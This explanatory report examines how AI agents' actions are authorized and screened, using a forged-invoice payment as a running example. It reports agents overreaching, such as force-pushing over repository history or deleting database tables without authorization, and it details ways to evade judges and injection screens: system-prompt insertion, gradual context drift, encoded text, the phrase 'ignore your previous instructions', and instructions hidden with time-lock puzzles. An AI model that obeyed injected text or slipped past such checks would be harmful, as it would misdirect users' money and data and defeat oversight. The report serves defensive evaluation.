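No one has G(u) when a real request arrives, and a gateway that had it would not need the certificate. But a company can write out G(u) for a sample of past requests and measure how often its certificates are too loose. This partly answers the calibration paradox, because the user's message still exists after the payment and independent readers can compare the two, although they may disagree about vague requests.

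The strength of a claim about the invoice payment therefore depends on what it compares:

| Claim | Can anyone confirm it afterwards? |
|---|---|
| The payment stayed within the signed limit | Yes, by comparing two numbers |
| The user approved the record | In part: a signature shows that the user's key signed it, but not that the user read it carefully |
| The record matches the user's message | Often, if independent readers agree on what the message means |
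| The payment is what the user wanted | No, although the user's later reaction is some evidence |

Bhatia and Neuman are right about the last claim. Zhu and Wang's definition does not refute them, but it shows that a service can make a narrower but still useful claim. A company that could reliably stop a £12,000 payment when the user wrote £1,200 would prevent a lot of harm without knowing anything about the user's mind.

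### Confirming what the user left out

If the user's message omits an account number, even a perfect interpretation of the message cannot supply it. PAuth treats such gaps as a separate problem of ambiguity, which the agent can resolve by reading the task back to the user. Immediate mode in Verifiable Intent also works as a read-back, because the user sees the final details before signing them.

When the user confirms a value the agent found, it becomes one the user has expressed, and software can then enforce it exactly. This works well for details the user knows, such as an amount, because they would notice £1,450 if they expected £1,200. It is less useful for an unfamiliar account number. The user may also be asleep when the agent needs an answer, which is one reason people want agents that can act on their own.

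The wording of the confirmation request could make a difference. Few people would notice a wrong digit in an account number, but more would probably stop if they read that the company had paid this supplier's last invoice into a different account.

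## How well do models judge whether an action fits the request?

A confirmation prompt is only useful if somebody reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them but only 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading the prompts, a habit known as approval fatigue. The approval rate alone would not show this, because most of the commands were probably safe to approve.

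Other users avoid the prompts. In Claude Code, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of employees who used its coding agent had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything.

A model judge is a language model or classifier that decides whether a proposed action should proceed. It can take over this work from people and avoid errors caused by boredom, but it can still misinterpret the request. Cisco, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a design and its error rates.

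### Matching the tool to the task

Cisco's Continuous Agent Semantic Authorization (CASA) is the closest of these designs to existing identity tools, because an OAuth authorization server makes the judgement before it grants access. El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, start from the possibility that the agent's own software is faulty or hostile. That software passes messages between the user, the model and the tools, so it could alter any of them. CASA therefore sends all its traffic through an interception layer, which records every message and makes five exact comparisons:

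| What the layer compares | What it can stop |
|---|---|
| The tool descriptions given to the model, with those the server supplied | A description that presents a transfer tool as a balance lookup |
| An outgoing call, with the model's last reply | A call that the model never requested |
| The tool name in the call, with the name the model wrote | A balance lookup that the software has swapped for a transfer |
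| The arguments in the call, with those the model wrote | An account number changed on the way to the bank |
| The result given to the model, with the one the server returned | A false balance |

The forged invoice passes all five comparisons because the model received genuine tool descriptions, requested the payment and wrote the forged account number, and the software sent the call unchanged. El Helou and colleagues give a similar example, in which hostile software adds an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to transfer 100 to a stranger before answering the user. This attack also passes every comparison, because the model requests the transfer.

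CASA adds a two-step judgement for such cases. A language model in the interception layer reads the conversation and writes a short description of the task, such as "pay the supplier's March invoice of £1,200". A second model, at the authorization server, then compares that description with the name and description of the tool the agent has requested. If the model judges that the tool suits the task, the server grants the scope for it. The server receives the short task description instead of the whole conversation, which reduces the cost and the amount of private text it handles.

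The second model does not receive the tool's arguments, so it would approve the payment tool for this task whether the agent intended to send £1,200 or £12,000, and to any account. CASA can replace a standing permission to make transfers with one that exists only while the user wants a transfer, but other checks have to control the amount and the account. CASA handles the easier part of the problem, since Zhu and Wang found that models identify the right kind of action more reliably than the right amount.

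### How CASA performed

ASTRA, the first of El Helou and colleagues' three datasets, pairs written tasks with tools from 12 business MCP servers. Its test set has 935 pairs, each labeled by whether the tool suits the task. Five language models checked the labels. When the models disagreed, five people reviewed the pair, and the team kept it only if all five people agreed. This made the labels more reliable but removed borderline cases, which a judge would find hardest.

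The other two datasets turn these pairs into conversations. In the first, which has 3,242 test conversations, some messages contain distractions. In one example, a user wants to remove a mistaken link between two Jira issues and also mentions a page number from another system, which an unsuitable tool would need as an argument. In the second, which has 1,870 test conversations, one model plays the user, another plays the assistant and a third invents the tool results. When the tool is unsuitable, the assistant has secret instructions to use it while appearing to help.

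The results below cover ASTRA and the multi-turn conversations between models. In each row, one model performed both steps. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

| Model | Single tasks: wrong approvals | Single tasks: wrong blocks | Agent conversations: wrong approvals | Agent conversations: wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 2% | 13% | 5% |
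| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 0% | 15% | 1% |

A clear, single task is fairly easy to match to a tool. In the longer conversations, the models approved between one in ten and one in five of the unsuitable tools, probably because the first step was to work out the task from a conversation that the assistant was deliberately steering. The larger Claude model wrongly approved more tools than the smaller one on both tests, so choosing a more capable model does not guarantee stricter judgments.

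Even these figures may be optimistic for real use. In the tests, the first model read only the part of the conversation before the first tool call, so its input never included documents the agent had fetched. The design also lets it read earlier tool results, so a forged line in an invoice could influence its description of the task. Each test conversation also involved only one tool. In practice, an agent may need to search a supplier register before paying an invoice, and a judge that considers each tool separately might block the search as irrelevant. El Helou and colleagues conclude that such checks are not yet enough on their own for long, high-stakes tasks.

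### What auto mode's judge receives

Anthropic's judge does receive the arguments. It is part of auto mode, which replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode as a preview on March 24. Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

The software first applies any rules the user has set to allow, refuse or ask about particular actions. It then lets most read-only actions and file edits within the project go ahead. Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and most calls to outside tools. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the judge.

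The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In the original design, Anthropic withheld two kinds of text:

- **The agent's own messages.** An agent might write that an action is safe because the user had implicitly approved it, and the judge might believe this.
- **The output of tools.** Web pages and files are where hostile instructions usually come from. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a web address, the judge does not need to read the file, because it can refuse the attempt to send them.

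Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the judge received everything, it caught fewer actions that went beyond the request. When it received only tool calls, it caught the most, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback of withholding tool output is that the judge cannot tell where a value came from. In the invoice example, it would see a request to pay £1,200 and an attempt to pay £1,200 to an account nobody has mentioned. A genuine account number from the invoice would look the same. The judge is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so it might well block both payments. Anthropic gives a similar example in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. Auto mode blocks this because the job might belong to somebody else.

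Anthropic has since given the judge more information, mostly from sources that an attacker cannot easily control. According to Anthropic's September documentation, the judge receives the project's instruction file and, before a command that would discard unsaved work, a report on whether any exists. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the judge also receives information on whether that repository is public. Developers can also attach their own notes to a tool's result. A company could use one to tell the judge whether an account number matches its supplier register, which would let the judge distinguish the genuine account from the forged one.

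Users can set limits in ordinary language. If a user writes "don't push", for example, the judge blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository. The judge rereads the conversation for every decision, so a limit is lost if Claude Code removes the message that set it when shortening a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

A separate detector scans tool output before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the detector adds a warning and passes the text on. An attacker therefore has to get past the detector or persuade the agent despite the warning, and then get the agent to propose a call that the judge accepts. The judge does not read the attacker's text, but it would still be a weak barrier against the forged invoice, because that payment closely resembles the one the user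 requested.

The user's request can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so everything it does may look authorized. The judge therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over. It also reviews everything the second agent did before the results go back, in case that agent followed instructions in hostile text along the way.

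### Two stages and their error rates

The judge works in two stages. In the first, a model is told to block the action if in doubt and answers in one word whether to block it. Most actions pass at this stage. If the model answers that the action should be blocked, it considers the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding.

Anthropic published these error rates in March, when the judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September the default was Claude Sonnet 5.

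| | Wrong blocks, real calls (10,000) | Wrong approvals, real overreaching actions (52) | Wrong approvals, synthetic data leaks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the wrong blocks but let more dangerous actions through. The 52 real actions came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. In these cases the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorized.

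The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use but also the least precise. It represents about nine of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, so it would leave out subtler ones, which a judge might also find harder.

In most of the wrong approvals that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites history in the shared repository. The judge treats the request as permission, although the user did not mention overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions to correct this but found no version that did more good than harm.

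*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each made the user's goal clear but left the target, the permitted extent of the changes or the risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized ones. More than a third of all the actions were file edits within the project, which never reach the judge. Of the 160 actions that reached it, the judge approved about 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the authorized ones.

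The evaluation shows that the error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user writes. Anthropic had warned at launch that the judge might approve risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. The evaluation does not show that Anthropic's 17% was wrong, because the tests used very different requests. Since the evaluation, Anthropic has added many blocking rules and changed the judge's model, so the same requests might give better results now.

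### How people compare

A judge that misses 17% of overreaching actions looks better when compared with a human reviewer. To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a prepared environment. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm.

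The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that the testers refused. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate did not change.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and an engineer responsible for a live database would probably be more careful. The comparison also covers only clearly dangerous commands, so it does not show who would do better on an ambiguous request, or how many safe commands the testers would have refused. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is very large, and the fall in attention is consistent with the approval rates in ordinary use.

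Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model rated the harm.

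Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find ones that auto mode would miss. Anthropic used some of the findings to improve the judge, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Overall, it wrongly approved 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent mistakes, so the 7% does not replace the earlier 17%.

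### Harm that the command does not show

A judge can understand a request and still make an error, because the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. A user may ask an agent to run `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and rebuilds a project. But a file in the project determines what `make clean` deletes, and in one example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same command deletes the source code.

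Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which carelessly carrying out a request would cause harm, and on another 102 in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the results reflect the design of auto mode more than Anthropic's models. In the first set, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. In the second, it occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. These comparisons are approximate because the runs without approval used a simpler program to operate the agent.

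In one of the failures, a user asks the agent to update a database with `make migrate`. Auto mode lets the command run, and it deletes three tables. The agent does what the user asked, and nothing in the request or the command shows that tables will be deleted.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. The judge receives a short report of what changed, and if it blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's judge in Claude Code with Caper, using the same models, harm on the hidden-harm tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

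They also made a harmless version of each of these tasks, with the same request and command. Without a report of the effects, Caper's judge blocked 62% of the harmless versions, because it could not rule out danger. With the report, it blocked 1%. When the judge instead received a prediction of the effects written by the same model, harm fell, but it still blocked 62% of the harmless versions. Stricter instructions would not have given the judge the information it lacked.

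A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the container. An agent cannot try a real bank transfer and then undo it, for example. A hostile tool could also detect the trial and run harmlessly until it ends, but neither set of tasks included this case.

### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit files in chosen folders and run commands that don't use the network. It needs approval for anything else. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of to the user. Auto-review doesn't check actions the sandbox already permits.

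Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

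With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. The exact numbers depend on the work and on how a company configures the sandbox.

The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's judge does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it normally gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing information, though it rarely does. For the invoice, it could see that the account number came from a line announcing new bank details. That might lead it to treat the payment as suspicious, or to accept the new account as correct. Auto-review considers a call to an MCP tool only if the tool's labels or the user's configuration require approval, so the payment might not reach the reviewer at all.

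Trębacz and colleagues report the following results with GPT-5.4 Thinking, since replaced by newer models, as the reviewer:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overreaching actions | 90.3% blocked |
| Synthetic prompt injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% blocked |
| The same test with deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% blocked |
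| MonitoringBench Hard | At least one action blocked in 96.1% of cases |

The approval rate shows how rarely Auto-review refuses requests, but not how well it detects danger, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. It also doesn't give an exact rate of wrong refusals, because Trębacz and colleagues used requests that users had approved, and users approve nearly everything. Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the 0.9% that it did.

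Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses among deletions and data tampering were too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. For MonitoringBench, they counted a case as a success if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is easier than refusing the harmful one.

In other tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI says Auto-review offers no guarantee, and that a model hiding its aims could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. For example, an agent could ruin the files in a folder it is allowed to edit, because those edits don't need a review.

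A refused agent might keep trying different versions of the same action until one passes. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Why most blocked calls may be legitimate

Even a judge with few wrong blocks can produce mostly false alarms if unauthorized calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls, of which 10 go beyond what users asked for. Anthropic's March figures imply that the judge catches 83% of the unauthorized calls and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others:

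- Unauthorized calls blocked: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3
- Legitimate calls blocked: 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400
- Unauthorized share of blocked calls: 8.3 / (8.3 + 400) ≈ 2%

So about 98% of the blocked calls would be legitimate. Catching more of the unauthorized calls would barely change this. If the judge caught all 10, the share would rise only to 2.4%. The number of unauthorized calls makes a much larger difference:

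| Unauthorized calls per 100,000 | Unauthorized calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked | Unauthorized share of blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |

The first row assumes a low rate for illustration, and a company under attack might have a rate closer to the one in the last row. The calculation also combines error rates from two datasets, which may not both hold for the same company.

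How much harm 400 wrong blocks do depends on how the system handles a blocked call. In Claude Code, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way, so a wrong block usually leads to one extra attempt. A payment service might instead send every blocked call to an employee, who would have to find eight bad payments among about 408. After dozens of false alarms, that employee might start approving by habit, as users do with permission prompts. About two unauthorized calls would also get through unblocked.

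### Why the figures do not form a ranking

It is tempting to compare Auto-review's wrong approvals of 9.7% on overreaching actions with auto mode's 17% and conclude that OpenAI has the better judge. But OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. On its own synthetic cases, which involved data leaks, auto mode's rate was 5.7%. The systems also differ in what they decide and in what their developers counted:

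| | CASA | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether a tool suits the task | Whether an action is safe and authorized | Whether an action may go beyond the sandbox |
| What it does not review | The arguments of a call | Most reads, and edits within the project | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Cases used to measure wrong approvals | Synthetic tasks and conversations | 52 real actions and 1,000 synthetic ones | Synthetic actions and attacks |
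| Meaning of "false positive" | A wrong approval | A wrong block | Not used: reports approvals and the share of dangerous actions blocked |

El Helou and colleagues' "false positive rate" of 10% to 20% counts unsuitable tools that CASA approved, while Anthropic's rate of 0.4% counts safe actions that auto mode blocked. The two rates measure opposite mistakes, so they aren't directly comparable.

A fair comparison would give every judge the same proposed actions and the same information about each one. A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs partly does this by running the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since then, and OpenAI updated Auto-review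 before Anthropic published the results.

However, the test compared whole products, whose agents differ in how well they resist injected text on their own. With permission checks switched off, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had very few successful attacks left to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The test therefore gives better evidence that Auto-review helps than that auto mode does, although auto mode scored better.

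## Can the text an agent reads be screened reliably?

Auto mode and Auto-review judge an action after injected text may already have influenced the agent. A screen examines text, such as a prompt, a document or a tool result, and tries to catch a prompt injection before the model reads it. In the invoice example, the client would fetch the file, screen its text, and pass the text to the model only if the screen found nothing suspicious.

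When a screen flags text, the software can drop it or stop and ask a person. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) counts either response to harmless text as a lost task because the agent no longer has what it needs to finish. Auto mode's detector instead adds only a warning.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest screens search for known phrases, such as "ignore your previous instructions". They are fast and always give the same result for the same text, but an attacker can get past them by using different words.

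A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from examples labeled as harmless or injected. It scores each text between 0 and 1, and the software flags any text that scores above a threshold, often 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces wrong blocks (harmless texts flagged) but increases wrong approvals (injections passed).

A company can also screen text with a general-purpose language model. Liu gave two such models the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Liu scored the result by how likely the model was to answer "Yes" rather than "No". This kind of screen can take the user's request into account, which most classifiers cannot. But an attacker can try to manipulate the screening model too, because it also reads the hostile text.

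### Why databases are easier to protect

Web developers have dealt with a similar attack on databases. Suppose a page lets staff look up a supplier's invoices and builds its query by pasting in whatever they type. For a supplier called Acme, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Acme'
```

If somebody types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, it receives this:

```sql
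SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The last condition is always true, so the database returns every supplier's invoices. Developers could screen out input that contains quotation marks, but that would also block a supplier called O'Brien.

The reliable way to prevent SQL injection is to write the query with a placeholder, `WHERE supplier = ?`, and send the supplier's name separately, rather than to screen what the visitor types. The database works out the structure of the query from the developer's text alone, then compares the name with the supplier column, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

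A placeholder in a database query can keep data from being run as a command because queries follow a fixed grammar, in which each part has one role. A language model has no equivalent. Rajagopalan and Rao's *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot distinguish an instruction hidden in a financial report from a request by the user. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow them, but it may still do so.

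### What the screen has to understand

The forged line in the invoice may contain no instruction at all, so a screen that looks for commands could easily miss it. A screen that flags every change of bank details would also flag genuine changes, because the same text can be authorized in one case and not in another.

An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages. Rajagopalan and Rao warn that an agent's context can shift gradually while every message looks harmless. One email might say that a supplier has moved to a new payment provider, and another, a week later, might give the provider's account number. A screen that scores each email separately would probably flag neither. It could reread the whole history each time, but that history keeps growing.

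The screen also has to read everything the agent can read. In the Bankr theft, a screen that could not decode Morse code would have had only dots and dashes to judge. The same problem arises with a language missing from a classifier's training data, or with words inside an image. The detectors in Liu's study take text, so other software would first have to extract the words from a scanned invoice, and it might not extract the same words as the agent's own model.

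Long text is a more practical problem. The detectors Liu tested process between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For most of them, Liu followed the developers' instructions and cut off anything longer, which would leave the end of a long contract unchecked. Two families of detector split the text into segments and use the highest score. This covers the whole text but takes more computation, and each extra segment is another chance to block harmless text by mistake. The general-purpose models that Liu used as judges were about 25 times the size of the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, and would have to run on every tool result while the agent waits.

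### Wrong blocks on ordinary tool results

Liu tested 15 detectors on the kind of text agents actually receive. The harmless examples came from simulated tasks in AgentDojo (office work, travel and banking) and τ-bench (customer service for a retailer and an airline). Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without any language model, so the results could not contain an attack. Liu then planted attacks and compared the new results with the clean ones to see which contained injected text. A third test, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

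These are the results for six of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's default threshold. For the other three columns, Liu reset each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

| Detector | AgentDojo results wrongly flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
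| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Some detectors would make an agent nearly unusable. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool result that contained only the message "Password updated." Wrong blocks also add up over a task. The AgentDojo tasks needed three or four tool results on average, but if an agent reads 50 results per task and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 40% of its harmless tasks would be stopped (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40). Because injected text is probably rare in ordinary traffic, most alarms could still be false, as with model judges.

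A company cannot predict these errors by testing a detector on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails, but tool results, unlike emails, are full of field names and punctuation. When Liu removed the field names from a set of AgentDojo results, PIGuard's wrong blocks fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught almost as many attacks. Detectors that did badly on one agent benchmark usually did badly on the other, so a trial on a company's own tool results should be informative.

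The trial needs to be large enough to measure how often the screen blocks harmless queries. *PVDetector* (2026) sets thresholds with 100 harmless queries and a target of wrongly blocking 1% or less. A screen that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless queries in the long run would still have about a one-in-five chance of meeting that target in a sample of 100.

Training can make detectors less likely to block harmless text. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes NotInject as a set of harmless sentences that contain the trigger words detectors look for. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), a detector flagged 65.2% of these sentences before it was trained on similar ones and 0.6% afterward. Its F1 score on the BIPIA benchmark, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. The improvement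 may be smaller on harmless text from other sources, because the training and test sentences both came from NotInject.

### Why a good score may not carry over

The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in the BIPIA benchmark and 2.1% in the AgentDojo benchmark. Across all 15 detectors, the rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated.

Liu traced PIGuard's result to its published training data, which contains 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The attacks in Liu's main test came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of email and table, but were not among those examples. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results that contained those texts and 55.8% of those with texts absent from its training data, so training on the wording gave it no advantage.

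Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack texts in the public datasets its developers had used. The developers had trained it on documents and tool results that contained planted instructions. Liu concludes that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training examples. This explanation is well supported for these two detectors, but the developers of the others have not published enough data to test it.

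The two general-purpose judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks. Both are small, old models, and a current one would probably do better at a higher cost. Liu gave the judges only one wording of the question, which was about actions. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught more than 60% of the attacks involving code but 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Nearly every screen missed most injections of harmless, unrelated tasks. For a payment agent, these misses matter less than missing an injected transfer, but they could ruin a summary that somebody relies on.

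All these attacks were fixed in advance. Liu calls the detection rates upper bounds, because an attacker who knows which screen a company uses can keep changing the text until it passes. Liu cites a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, which found that defences tested only on fixed attacks fail when attackers adapt to them. This does not affect the rates of wrong blocks, which do not depend on an attacker.

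### A model's own resistance

AI companies publish a different kind of figure in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They usually report how often an injection misleads the agent. *Utility Under Attack* argues that this rate doesn't distinguish attacks that a screen removes from attacks that the model reads and ignores. The rate also doesn't measure how much harmless text a screen would block.

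According to figures VentureBeat took from Claude Opus 4.6's February system card, none of 200 prompt-injection attempts succeeded when the model worked in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. The model did much worse when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. More recent figures come from Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and from Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

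| Model and date of figures (2026) | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% |
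| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Instructions hidden in material from tools | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Instructions hidden in material from tools | 2.87% |

Safeguards around Opus 4.6 helped, but persistent attackers still succeeded more than half the time. The figures for Fable 5 and the GPT models are better read as measures of each model's own resistance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, places prompt injection under model safety. The GPT-6 Sol figure is 100% minus the reported robustness of 97.13%.

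Models are getting better at resisting hidden instructions. The rate for Fable 5 is down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's models almost always withstand direct attacks, in which users themselves try to override higher-priority instructions. These attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while hidden instructions succeeded roughly 75 times as often. The companies' tests differ too much to rank their models, and none of these percentages measures a real company's chance of a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table describes slightly older models.

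System cards also describe filters unrelated to injected text. The safeguards described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 stop the model from doing certain dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. They restrict what users can get from the model, so a company should not rely on them to catch text injected into its invoices.

### A proof about prompt filters

Some researchers argue that the difficulty is fundamental. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no screen much faster than the model can reliably detect harmful prompts. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which somebody can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a long calculation. The puzzle is to compute

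f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r again and again, t times in a row, and extra computers do not help.

The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut. Suppose n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings.

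The proof then runs as follows:

1. An attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts normally makes random choices between words. The attacker replaces the random numbers behind those choices with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, so the prompt reads like any other.
3. The model works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.
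4. The screen does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

The result depends on the puzzle being as hard as cryptographers believe, harmless prompts being varied, the screen having no access to the model's internal workings, and the model looking for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is contrived, but they note that a weakness in Ethereum contracts also seemed contrived until a thief used it to take more than $60 million in 2016.

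They also prove that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no practical screen can find the hidden instructions, no matter how much longer it runs than the model. This result applies only if the model cooperates with the attacker.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their proofs show only that some models defeat such filters. A company could still use a screen as capable as its agent, although that would be expensive, or one that examines the model's internal activity. It could also check what the agent does. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit on filtering a model's outputs, but only where harm is hard to recognize. They note that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. For example, an attacker could use a puzzle to hide an instruction to pay a stranger, but the tool call would still contain the stranger's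 account number, which software can compare with the supplier register.

### Screening as one layer

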